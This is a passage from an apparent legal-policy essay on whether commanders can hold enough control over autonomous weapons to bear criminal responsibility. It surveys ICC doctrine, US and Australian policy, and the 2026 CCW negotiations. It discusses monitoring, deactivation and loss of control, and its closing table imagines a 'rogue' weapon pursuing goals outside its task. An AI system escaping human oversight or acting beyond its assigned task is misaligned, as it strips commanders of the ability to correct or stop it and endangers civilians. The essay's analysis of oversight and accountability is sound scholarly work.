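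But notice alone is not enough to make the operator guilty, because the operator must also have the mental element of the later crime. The ICC's appeal judges have interpreted Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty about future consequences. Suppose investigators find that a drone attacks the wrong target in 2 percent of missions. Its operator now knows of a real danger, but on any given mission is far from certain that civilians will die. The general's "should have known" standard is lower, but it applies only if the operator or another subordinate commits a crime. The operator's knowledge of the danger might be enough under law that accepts recklessness, such as Additional Protocol I's rule on wilful attacks.

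The general's position may differ from the operator's. If each mission carries an independent 2 percent risk of a wrongful strike, the chance of at least one in 200 missions is about 98 percent. A general who approves the whole campaign knowing this accepts a near certainty of hitting some wrong target, while each operator faces only a small risk. It is uncertain whether a court would add up the missions in this way, and it would still have to decide whether foreseeing such mistakes amounts to intentionally attacking civilians. If the court decided that it does, the general would be directly responsible under Article 25, and Article 28 would be unnecessary.

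This fits Spadaro's preference for ensuring that a human has enough control over an autonomous weapon to be directly responsible for the wrongs it causes. Article 28 could then apply to that person's superiors in the ordinary way.

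## The view that a commander's existing duties set the control required

Spadaro's approach depends on how much human control over an autonomous weapon is enough. Miller, a US Army lawyer, derives that amount from duties commanders already have. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must also report and investigate apparent violations. A commander needs whatever control over the weapon these duties require. The duties concern the attack, so it doesn't matter whether the weapon is more like a soldier or a howitzer.

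Miller offers this as a definition of "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners use for the control they want the law to guarantee. Without a definition, one government could take the phrase to mean carrying out the commander's intent, and another could take it to mean direct human control of everything the weapon does. Under Miller's definition, a weapon's design must allow commanders to do three things:

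1. understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their troops
2. limit, at a minimum, where and when it operates
3. investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

The power to stop the weapon after launch is not on the list. Miller would require human supervision only where the weapon's reliability and the setting make it necessary.

### The same weapon on a road, in a town and at sea

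Miller's main example is an imaginary weapon that finds and destroys enemy tanks. If tests show that it mistakes civilian objects for tanks much less often than a human would, the commander may need few other controls, and choosing it could count as a precaution to protect civilians. If it is slightly worse than a human, the commander could use it only on roads far from towns, when few civilians drive there, and set up roadblocks to keep them out. Helicopters, whose pilots are better at telling fighters from civilians, could support the infantry in the towns.

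If the weapon is used closer to a town, the commander might also need to mark hospitals, religious buildings and crowded districts as places it may not fire on. US forces already use digital systems to enforce such limits. If the weapon still cannot reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles, a person would have to supervise it or approve its targets.

The same error rate can produce far more mistakes in one setting than in another. If the weapon mistook one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, it would make about one such mistake every 100 days on a remote road with ten civilian vehicles a day, and about five a day on a town's ring road with 5,000. Area and time limits could plausibly be enough only on the remote road.

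The open sea is easier still, at least far from shipping lanes, because there are few civilians and a warship is large and has a distinctive radar signature. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude. But in *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) rejects them for close combat on land, where a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Miller would use test results to decide whether a weapon could cope with such situations, but Ramos thinks more data will not solve the problem, because the weapon calculates probabilities and does not judge what people intend.

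Even at sea, a commander may need to do more than limit where and for how long a weapon operates. A warship's radar signature does not change when its crew surrenders, so a weapon that relies on the signature alone would attack a ship that the law protects.

Enemy jamming complicates any plan that depends on supervision. Miller proposes that the commander decide in advance what the weapon does if it loses contact. The weapon may continue if the attack would be lawful without supervision, and must otherwise stop attacking. A commander who cannot give the weapon such an instruction must plan as though nobody will be supervising it.

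### Responsible command and command accountability

Miller draws on *The Law of Armed Conflict: An Operational Approach* (2019), a textbook by Geoffrey Corn and four other specialists in military law. It describes commanders as the focal point of military discipline, responsible for ensuring that their units fight lawfully. Commanders do much of this work before the fighting, by training soldiers and making clear what conduct is unacceptable.

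A captain exercising responsible command can spend months shaping how a platoon will behave, but engineers and testers have largely settled how an autonomous weapon will behave before the captain receives it. More of the responsibility for preparation therefore falls on the senior officers who approve the weapon and tell units what it can do. The captain can still learn what the testers found, train the crew and refuse missions for which the weapon is unsuitable. This division of responsibility fits the textbook's position, as Miller reports it, that liability depends on a commander's relationship to subordinates and not on rank.

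James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, uses the broader idea of command accountability in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). Commanders are accountable for the weapons their forces use, and can face administrative and disciplinary measures as well as criminal prosecution. An army could reprimand the general in the school case or remove them from command without proving that anyone intended to attack civilians.

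Soldiers are familiar with this kind of accountability. In 2009 Ramos's snipers, machine-gunners and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm the enemy's position, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The platoon hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told a superior that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. An honest mistake like that may not be a crime, but an army can still ask whether the officer should have checked further.

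Kraska's approach avoids the problem of finding a guilty subordinate, but it relies on armies to discipline their own officers, which they may be reluctant to do after an operation they consider successful. A reprimand is also a very mild response to the deaths of dozens of children. A state can also hold an officer accountable for a weapon as a matter of policy without showing that the officer had "effective control" under Article 28.

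### Deciding in advance what the weapon may do

Some weapons are hard or impossible for people to follow in real time. A program defending a network may react within a fraction of a second, an underwater vehicle may travel for weeks with nothing happening, and a swarm may contain too many drones for one person to watch. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders make the important decisions beforehand and record them in an "advance control directive".

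The proposed directive is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. For a weapon, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts to simulate the mission, slowing down fast operations and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The resulting directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and who is responsible for each function. It would also set safety procedures and require records for later review. Senior commanders would have to understand the directives for the weapons under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for using them.

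Such a document could be useful evidence in court. If it listed poor performance in fog, the commander who signed it could hardly deny knowing about it. A careful directive that the crew followed would help the commander show that he or she had taken reasonable measures.

The medical comparison also gives reasons for doubt. Devitt acknowledges considerable evidence that advance care directives do not improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illnesses develop in ways that patients and doctors did not foresee. War is at least as unpredictable. Devitt replies that armies can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for. Such restrictions are sensible, but they do not help when something unplanned happens within them. If a market opens on a square that was empty that morning, a soldier can notice it, but a weapon that is out of contact will respond to it only if its designers or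 commander anticipated something like it.

### US policy

At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, the US delegation argued that "meaningful human control" was ambiguous and that the real issue was whether machines help commanders and operators carry out their intentions. Miller bases commanders' duties on their authority over the whole operation, citing among other sources the working paper the delegation submitted that March, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

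A general also plans an artillery bombardment as a whole, but gunners or the officers directing them still decide where the shells should land. If an autonomous weapon chooses the individual targets instead, the general's decisions about the operation may be the only human control over that choice, so the general has to make them more carefully.

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

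The 2012 version, which Miller quotes, also required tests to show that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and that they rarely fail in ways that lead to unintended attacks. Certain autonomous weapons also had to pass a senior review, in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that the weapon met 11 additional requirements, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

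It is hard to tell how well the review works, so it is poor evidence that commanders receive well-tested weapons. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. CSIS, a Washington think tank, took the lack of applicants as evidence that the review was demanding. Breaking Defense pointed out that there might have been no suitable weapon, or officials might have granted waivers. Both versions of the directive allow the deputy secretary of defence to waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need".

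#### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the early September deadline, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed.

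A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile finished a draft defence bill that would write the "human judgment" standard into law. The standard had lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), and the draft tried to make it more specific. Weapons would have to:

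- allow human operators to supervise them, intervene and end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give the people controlling them adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets.

The draft goes further than Miller by requiring every weapon to allow supervision. Its fourth requirement, for records, would help with one of Miller's three abilities, because investigators need those records to find out what went wrong.

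### Australia's system of control

Australia described its own approach in 2019. As Devitt summarises it, the government and the armed forces control a weapon through a series of decisions:

1. They set legal and policy limits and design the weapon within them.
2. They test, review and certify it, and train the people who will use it.
3. They give strategic guidance before deployment and choose weapons and operating limits.
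4. The government approves the deployment, and the force completes its training for it.
5. Those using the weapon follow targeting permissions, rules of engagement and set procedures.

At any stage, officials may later examine how the force used the weapon, so everyone must keep records that an auditor can follow.

Both countries rely heavily on decisions made before an attack. The best-known part of the US directive is a standard for the weapon's design, backed by a review that officials can waive. Australia puts more emphasis on the whole sequence of decisions, including the orders for a particular operation. This fits the duty-based view well, because a weapon that was safe enough to buy may still be unsuitable for use in a particular town. But a series of approvals protects civilians only if someone at each stage is willing to withhold approval.

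### What a commander should have known

A commander is unlikely to understand exactly how a neural network turns a camera image into a target, and the "should have known" standard in Article 28 does not require this. But Miller, citing Corn's textbook, says that commanders must look for reasonably available information. They cannot rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates if they should have realised these were unreliable.

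That information includes test results. Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the US Army, told Miller that a commander must begin with what the weapon was designed to do and what tests show it can do "reliably and consistently". A good overall score is not enough. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot that reports 95 percent confidence that it sees an enemy truck. This figure may be trustworthy in conditions that resemble the robot's training data, but in fog the robot might classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A careful commander would ask where and in what weather the weapon was tested, and whether the testers had tried to deceive it.

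In Miller's view, a known failure rate makes a weapon unlawful everywhere only if it is so high that commanders could not direct the weapon at a military target under any battlefield conditions. But a commander who knows the rate should also find out roughly how many civilian vehicles pass through the area.

Training affects what each person in the chain of command should have known. If headquarters exaggerates the weapon's reliability, the senior officer may face discipline for training subordinates badly. A junior officer who should have recognised the weapon's limits may also be liable. As armies train more specialists, commanders will find it harder to plead ignorance. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it to begin operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes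 a memo that gave officials until 4 December 2026 to direct the services on career fields for robotics.

Miller and Spadaro both treat a weapon's first malfunction as a warning that makes further ones foreseeable. This oversimplifies, because a second failure can have a different cause, and a software update can introduce new faults. News of the first failure may also never reach other units that use the weapon. The Senate committee's draft would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders could then learn from other units' incidents, and a prosecutor could more easily show that they should have done so.

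Miller also thinks the lawful use of autonomous weapons will depend on AI whose reasons people can examine. Otherwise, investigators could not explain an unexpected attack, and commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. This requirement may be too strict, because if investigators can show that the weapon repeatedly mistakes buses for tanks in fog, a commander can ban its use in fog without knowing which part of the network is responsible. But if they can neither explain nor reproduce the error, Miller's conclusion seems right.

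### Necessary and reasonable measures

The appeal judges in Bemba wanted courts to identify specific measures that a commander could have taken. In the school case, there were several such measures besides reducing the search area. The general could have marked the school as a protected site, required a person to approve each target, or, after the earlier mistakes, suspended the weapon until experts had investigated them. Most of these measures would have been little burden. A commander without the expertise to examine the software could send the incident to someone who had it.

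Still, Miller says little about who committed the underlying crime that Article 28 requires. Miller accepts that there is probably no violation if a satellite-guided bomb goes astray and kills civilians, but argues that a commander who keeps using the bombs without investigating could be criminally liable. Without a guilty subordinate, a prosecutor would again have to rely on Article 25 and face the problem of proving intent.

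Miller's standard also differs from the effective control test because it sets out the control a commander ought to keep, while Article 28 concerns the control the commander actually had. A general who releases a weapon with no limits and no way to recall it has failed Miller's standard badly. But if the weapon counted as a subordinate, the general could use the same facts to argue that he or she had no effective control over it. Miller's standard is therefore more useful to armies deciding how to use a weapon than to courts deciding when to convict under Article 28.

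### Whether a flexible standard excuses weak control

Critics can object that a standard which varies with the circumstances will let armies justify having little control. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised US directive an "inadequate response" to the legal and accountability concerns about these weapons. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum, so a commander could say that jamming made supervision impossible, and officials could say that an urgent military need justified skipping the review. Miller lists speed and resistance to jamming among the main advantages of weapons that operate without human input, so armies could excuse a lack of control by citing the same conditions that make them want these weapons.

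Miller answers that difficult conditions, such as jamming, also limit what a commander may lawfully do. A commander who cannot keep enough control must choose another weapon or call off the attack. A fixed rule requiring a person to approve every shot could also stop a ship at sea from defending itself against a volley of missiles, yet an analyst's 20-second check of a name in a crowded city might satisfy it.

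This answer is convincing in principle, but courts might not apply it so strictly. Bemba had chosen to send his troops abroad, and the judges who acquitted him still took into account how hard it was to command them from a distance. A general who chose to use a weapon beyond radio range could make a similar argument.

A flexible standard can be combined with a fixed minimum. Miller's minimum is low, since a weapon that nobody can watch or recall may meet it if the commander can limit where and when the weapon operates. The Senate committee's draft would set a higher minimum by requiring every covered weapon to allow supervision and intervention. It would leave stricter limits, where more civilians are at risk, to the commander's judgment.

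## The view that commanders cannot have enough control and new rules are needed

A law requiring every autonomous weapon to allow supervision would limit what armies can buy, but it would not necessarily help a court convict a general who used a weapon that nobody could supervise.

Suppose two generals send the same model of drone after enemy lorries. One keeps the radio link, so an operator can watch the drone and stop it. The other has the radio removed because the enemy might jam it. Both drones destroy a civilian bus. If a court accepted the drones as subordinates, it could more easily convict the first general, who had the power to prevent the strike and did not use it. The second general took the greater risk with civilian lives but has the better defence, because nobody could control the drone after launch.

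Critics of autonomous weapons see a basic flaw in relying on command responsibility, because commanders answer for less as their weapons become more independent. They want new rules but disagree about which ones.

### From Roff to the war in Ukraine

Heather Roff, a scholar of the ethics of war, made an early version of the argument in *The Strategic Robot Problem* (2014). Modern armies choose targets through a long process in which commanders set objectives and their staffs develop and check targets that serve those objectives. Roff argued that a machine that could draw up its own target list would undermine the command and control through which people direct a war. Most weapons in use today look for types of target that people have specified, so Roff's argument applies fully only to more independent machines.

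In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch considered who a court might blame for harm caused by a fully autonomous weapon. A commander might be unable to foresee what the weapon would do or to stop it in time, especially if it had lost contact or acted faster than a person could. Programmers and manufacturers would rarely have intended the harm, and victims who sued them in the United States would face rules that protect the armed forces and their contractors. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on these weapons.

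Rebecca Crootof described a similar problem in *War Torts* (2016). An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case nobody has committed a war crime. Crootof thought a ban was unlikely to succeed and might do harm, and wanted states to be liable instead.

The gap that Crootof describes comes from a lack of intent. Even an operator who can always stop the weapon may fail to notice a mistake in time. More control would therefore reduce the number of wrongful strikes, but it would not make anyone guilty of those that still happened.

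The war in Ukraine has made commanders' loss of control less hypothetical. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants in a field near Bakhmut about two years ago. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is most concerned about drones that fly without a radio link, often because of jamming. Once the link is gone, only decisions made before launch can count towards anyone's liability. Those decisions concern a category of target rather than a particular object, because developers train the software on examples of the category and never show it the object it will attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz accepts that such an attack may breach the duty to verify targets, but doubts that a prosecutor could prove the necessary intent.

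Castellanos-Jankiewicz also writes that nobody can verify what such drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is too sweeping, because forensic analysis of the Zaporizhzhia drone showed how it had steered itself. But investigators may not be able to tell from wreckage why a drone hit one building rather than another. The Bakhmut strike shows that people can kill without choosing individual victims, but it isn't an example of a responsibility gap, because the law of war generally allows attacks on enemy combatants.

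### Whether human soldiers leave the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller, an international criminal lawyer, thinks critics of autonomous weapons overstate the gap between humans and machines. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that they compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and is not swayed by fear or anger. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) cites an earlier article by Heller and Lena Trabucco, which likewise suggests that the debate tends to play down human limitations.

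The comparison with human soldiers also matters for responsibility. A court may have nobody to convict after a gunner's honest mistake, just as it may after a drone's error. Many soldiers who do commit crimes never face trial.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the responsibility gap depends partly on whether one measures the share or the number of mistakes for which nobody can be convicted. Suppose human crews hit the wrong target in 10 of every 1,000 attacks, and a court could convict somebody for two of those mistakes. If drones made five mistakes in 1,000 attacks and nobody could be convicted for any of them, that share would rise from 80 to 100 percent, but the number would fall from eight to five. If the drones were so cheap that the army launched ten times as many attacks, the number would be 50.

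The gap will widen in absolute terms unless the weapons make few enough mistakes to offset both the loss of convictions and any increase in attacks. A well-tested weapon at sea may meet this condition, but an experimental drone in a town is much less likely to. Even if the gap does not widen in absolute terms, people could still object to the share of deaths for which nobody is to blame.

### Releasing a weapon nobody can control

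Another reply is that the second general did wrong before the drone found the bus. The ICRC maintains that the law of war already prohibits weapons that users cannot reliably direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. It is especially concerned about weapons that change how they work after activation through machine learning, because users may be unable to understand or predict them. On this view, a lack of control is evidence of a breach rather than an excuse. Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions a related position, that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for whatever follows.

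This reply works only if the general broke a duty at the time of launch. Removing the radio is not enough to show that, since artillery shells cannot be recalled either. A prosecutor or disciplinary board would need evidence that the drone could not tell buses from lorries, or that the general should have known that buses used the road. If the general had good test results, the road was closed, and the drone hit the only bus that got past the roadblock, the general may not have broken any duty.

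Proving a crime is even harder. The Yugoslavia tribunal heard a similar case, that of Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader whose forces fired rockets at Zagreb in 1995. In 2007 the trial judges found that the rockets, which carried cluster munitions, could not hit specific targets at that range, and convicted Martić of attacks on civilians. The choice of an uncontrollable weapon can therefore help to prove a crime. But Martić had ordered the attacks in retaliation for a Croatian offensive, so the judges had other evidence of intent. A general who sends an unreliable drone to attack enemy lorries would have a much stronger defence.

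The Rome Statute also has no separate crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor at the ICC would again face the problem of proving intent. The reply therefore works best in disciplinary proceedings and in claims against the state. It can support a conviction if the general knew that disaster was nearly certain, or if the court accepts recklessness as enough for guilt.

None of this makes a careful general guilty, and perhaps a careful general should not be. A responsibility gap is a problem if somebody behaved badly and escapes blame. If everyone took proper care and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, it may be fair that nobody goes to prison, though the victims still need compensation.

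### Bans, limits and liability

The main proposals differ in what a victim or a prosecutor would have to prove.

| Remedy | What someone must prove | Who would be liable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems people cannot control | The weapon falls under the ban | The state, and individuals if the law makes use a crime | States must agree on how much unpredictability is too much |
| Limits on targets, area and duration | The user exceeded a limit | The state, and perhaps the user | Mistakes can still happen within the limits |
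| State liability for war torts | The weapon's use seriously violated the law of war | The state | An unforeseeable mistake may not be a violation |
| Strict liability | The weapon caused the harm | The state or the manufacturer | Payment does not establish that anyone did wrong |

In the March 2026 version of its position paper, the ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of their operation, and could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The ICRC also asks for "effective human supervision, timely intervention and deactivation" or, where necessary, for weapons that destroy or neutralise themselves. These rules would have barred the second general from using the drone on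 a road with buses, with or without the radio.

A ban would have some precedent. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has separate protocols on particular weapons, and a 1995 protocol prohibited blinding lasers before armies had widely adopted them. In 2017 the ICC's member states added the use of blinding lasers to the Rome Statute's list of war crimes, for the states that accept the amendment.

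A similar amendment for uncontrollable autonomous weapons would solve much of the problem with the two generals. The crime would be using the prohibited weapon, so the lack of control would help to prove the charge. An operator who knowingly launched one would have committed a crime even if the later strike was a mistake. The operator would also be an ordinary human subordinate under Article 28, so superiors could be responsible for failing to prevent the launch. This would not require changing Article 28 or treating the drone as a member of the forces. The ban would be difficult to draft, because prosecutors would need a definition of "unpredictable" that an officer could apply before launch.

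Limits on area and duration are easier to check. A court can compare the general's orders with where and when the drone operated, even if it cannot reconstruct what the drone's software did. But breaking a limit would be a breach by the state, and would be a crime only if national or international law made it one.

Crootof uses the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible, by analogy with the civil law that lets injured people claim damages without proving a crime. Claims would be made against the state instead of the officer. A state can pay more than an officer can, and the prospect of paying might lead its army to test weapons better. But a war tort still requires a violation. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon failed unforeseeably, the state could argue that the strike was a lawful attack that went wrong.

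Strict liability would avoid that argument, because victims would only have to prove that the weapon harmed them. Space law already has such a rule. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union agreed to pay half. Those two states were at peace and could negotiate, but civilians bombed by an army at war with their government may find no court willing to hear their claim.

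Human Rights Watch raised a different objection, that compensation without fault helps victims but does not assign blame or punish wrongdoing. Strict liability can therefore supplement criminal law but not replace it. It suits the careful general's accident, but it would be a poor response to the general who took out the radio and ignored the buses. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants enforceable duties for the states that use unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Company liability could reach the people best able to fix the software, as long as trade secrets and military secrecy do not prevent victims from proving which product hit them.

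### Weapons that obey every rule

Shany and Shereshevsky set aside the question of responsibility. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than human soldiers and better at following the law, but still object to them.

The law of war generally permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to. A soldier who sees an enemy bathing in a river may lawfully shoot, but can decide not to. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom to hold back is fundamental to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war. An autonomous weapon systematically uses force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that meaningful human control should be a legal requirement even for weapons that never break a rule. They find some support for this requirement in the general principles of the law of war, and more in human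 rights law.

The most obvious reply is that a commander can program restraint. A general could forbid a drone to attack anyone who is not carrying a weapon, even where the law would allow it, and the drone would obey more reliably than angry soldiers. But a rule chosen in advance is not the same as one person deciding to spare another, and it covers only the cases the general thought of. Long-range artillery is a harder problem for Shany and Shereshevsky. Its crews may never see the people they kill, so they often have no chance to show mercy either. Few people think this makes artillery unlawful, which makes it hard to argue that the chance to show mercy is essential.

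No form of liability would satisfy this objection, because a lawful strike is neither a war tort nor a crime. Strict liability might compensate victims, but Shany and Shereshevsky's concern is that nobody had the chance to refrain from the strike. Of the remedies in the table, only a ban or strict limits could address that concern. Such a rule would govern when armies may use autonomous weapons and would not change the test for a commander's guilt.

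### The Geneva texts on control

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for 12 years. They decide by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which are not legally binding. Under one, people must retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, armies should operate these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

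These words describe how a state should organise its forces and do not define effective control. They also offer little support for the view that a weapon can be a subordinate. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* lists another possible point of agreement from the talks, that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines".

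In 2023 the CCW's member states asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with international law. It gave states the duty to ensure this, partly by operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations.

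By 1 September 2026 the relevant paragraph, number 36, had several parts. Bonnie Docherty listed them in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026):

- oversight by a "responsible chain of command"
- limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements
- assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters
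- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

Docherty urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the new wording was "control and human judgment", which leaves room to argue that the control need not be human. At the United Nations talks, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

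The group adopted its report on 4 September. US and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable", and for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Removing "predictable" matters most for the gap argument, because predictability would let a commander foresee a strike. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a later meeting that the report still requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last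 minute, some of them fundamental.

The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon could also leave out some difficult cases. It covers systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that this wording is broad enough to include separate sensors that could feed data to a weapon, even if they do not. But on the last day the chair distinguished a category of targets, within which the system chooses, from a specific group that the attackers have picked. The United Nations transcript suggests that a system attacking such a group may fall outside the definition. The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone could argue that it falls outside the definition because they had picked the tanks at one petrol station.

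None of these texts would amend Article 28. Only the ICC's member states can do that, and the United States and Russia are not members. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) and do not require constant direct human control. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form.

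A binding text could still affect trials indirectly. If states had to ensure that every weapon could be deactivated, commanders would more often be able to prevent a strike, and judges could treat removing a weapon's radio as a failure to take reasonable measures. But prosecutors would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol early in the week. At about two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both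 terms were removed by half past three, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

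Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty that way, and it requires its members to punish people who break its rules. They could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons with the same requirement, without waiting for consensus. But it would bind only the states that joined, and given their present positions, the United States and Russia would not join.

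## Whether the power to limit, watch and stop a weapon is effective control

Even if a treaty required every autonomous weapon to have an off switch, courts would still have to decide whether a general who held the switch had effective control. If a court accepted the weapon as a subordinate, the prosecutor would have to prove that the general had a material ability to prevent or repress its crimes, or to submit the matter for prosecution. Most of the evidence would concern what the general could do before launch, during the flight and after the strike.

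### Before, during and after an attack

Before launch, a general can limit a weapon's types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the circumstances in which it may fire (its rules of engagement). Buchan and Tsagourias write that such limits make a weapon's operation "more deterministic and predictable". The limits also work without a radio link. A drone ordered to stay east of a river will normally stay there, as a patrol would.

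Limits on area and time are more dependable than limits on the type of target. A rule against attacking buses fails if the drone mistakes a bus for a lorry, because the rule relies on the same software that made the mistake. A rule to fire only at armed people has the same weakness. Limits on area and time need only a position and a clock, so the weapon does not have to recognise anything, though jamming can disrupt satellite positioning.

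Limits also don't prevent strikes that fall within them. A weapon barred from crossing the river can still hit a school on the near bank. A case that reaches court will usually concern a strike inside the limits, so the prosecutor will have to argue that the general could have set narrower ones.

A supervisor can stop a wrongful strike during the weapon's flight only if several steps succeed in turn. The weapon must send a report of what it is about to attack, and the report must arrive. The supervisor must have permission to intervene and enough time to check the report, and must notice the mistake. The command to stop must then reach the weapon before it fires. A stop button is therefore weak evidence of control unless the prosecutor can also show that the other steps worked.

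Good monitoring also makes it easier to prove what the commander knew. Buchan and Tsagourias think that if a weapon reports each target before attacking and then attacks a civilian network, a court can infer that the commander knew a crime was coming. They would not draw that inference from reports that were incomplete, unintelligible or too numerous to handle.

After a strike, the general can ground the other weapons of the same type and have the fault corrected. A prosecutor might argue that this amounts to effective control, since the power to punish can be enough with human soldiers. But soldiers who expect punishment may behave better beforehand, whereas the prospect of repair doesn't affect a drone in flight. The argument would also give nearly every commander effective control over nearly every weapon, because almost any army can ground its own drones.

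The power to withdraw a weapon is much better evidence of effective control in a case about a second strike than in a case about the first. If a general keeps a model in service after it hits a school, and it then hits another, the general could have prevented the second strike by leaving the weapon at the base.

### From close supervision to a rogue weapon

Buchan and Tsagourias discuss several situations that run roughly from the most control to the least.

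| Situation | What the commander can still do | Buchan and Tsagourias's view |
|---|---|---|
| Close supervision in real time | Change the task, correct faults, abort the attack or deactivate the weapon | The commander has effective control |
| A weapon too fast to follow, or one that sends back too much data | Intervene in theory, but perhaps not in practice | Control is open to question and needs proof in each case |
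| A weapon cut off from communication, like Stuxnet | Nothing until contact returns | Control is open to question and needs proof in each case |
| A weapon that carries out an order differently from what the commander meant | Depends on the link and the time available | The weapon is still under command, though the degree of control may be in doubt |
| A "rogue" weapon pursuing a goal outside its task | Depends on the link and the time available | The commander does not have effective control |

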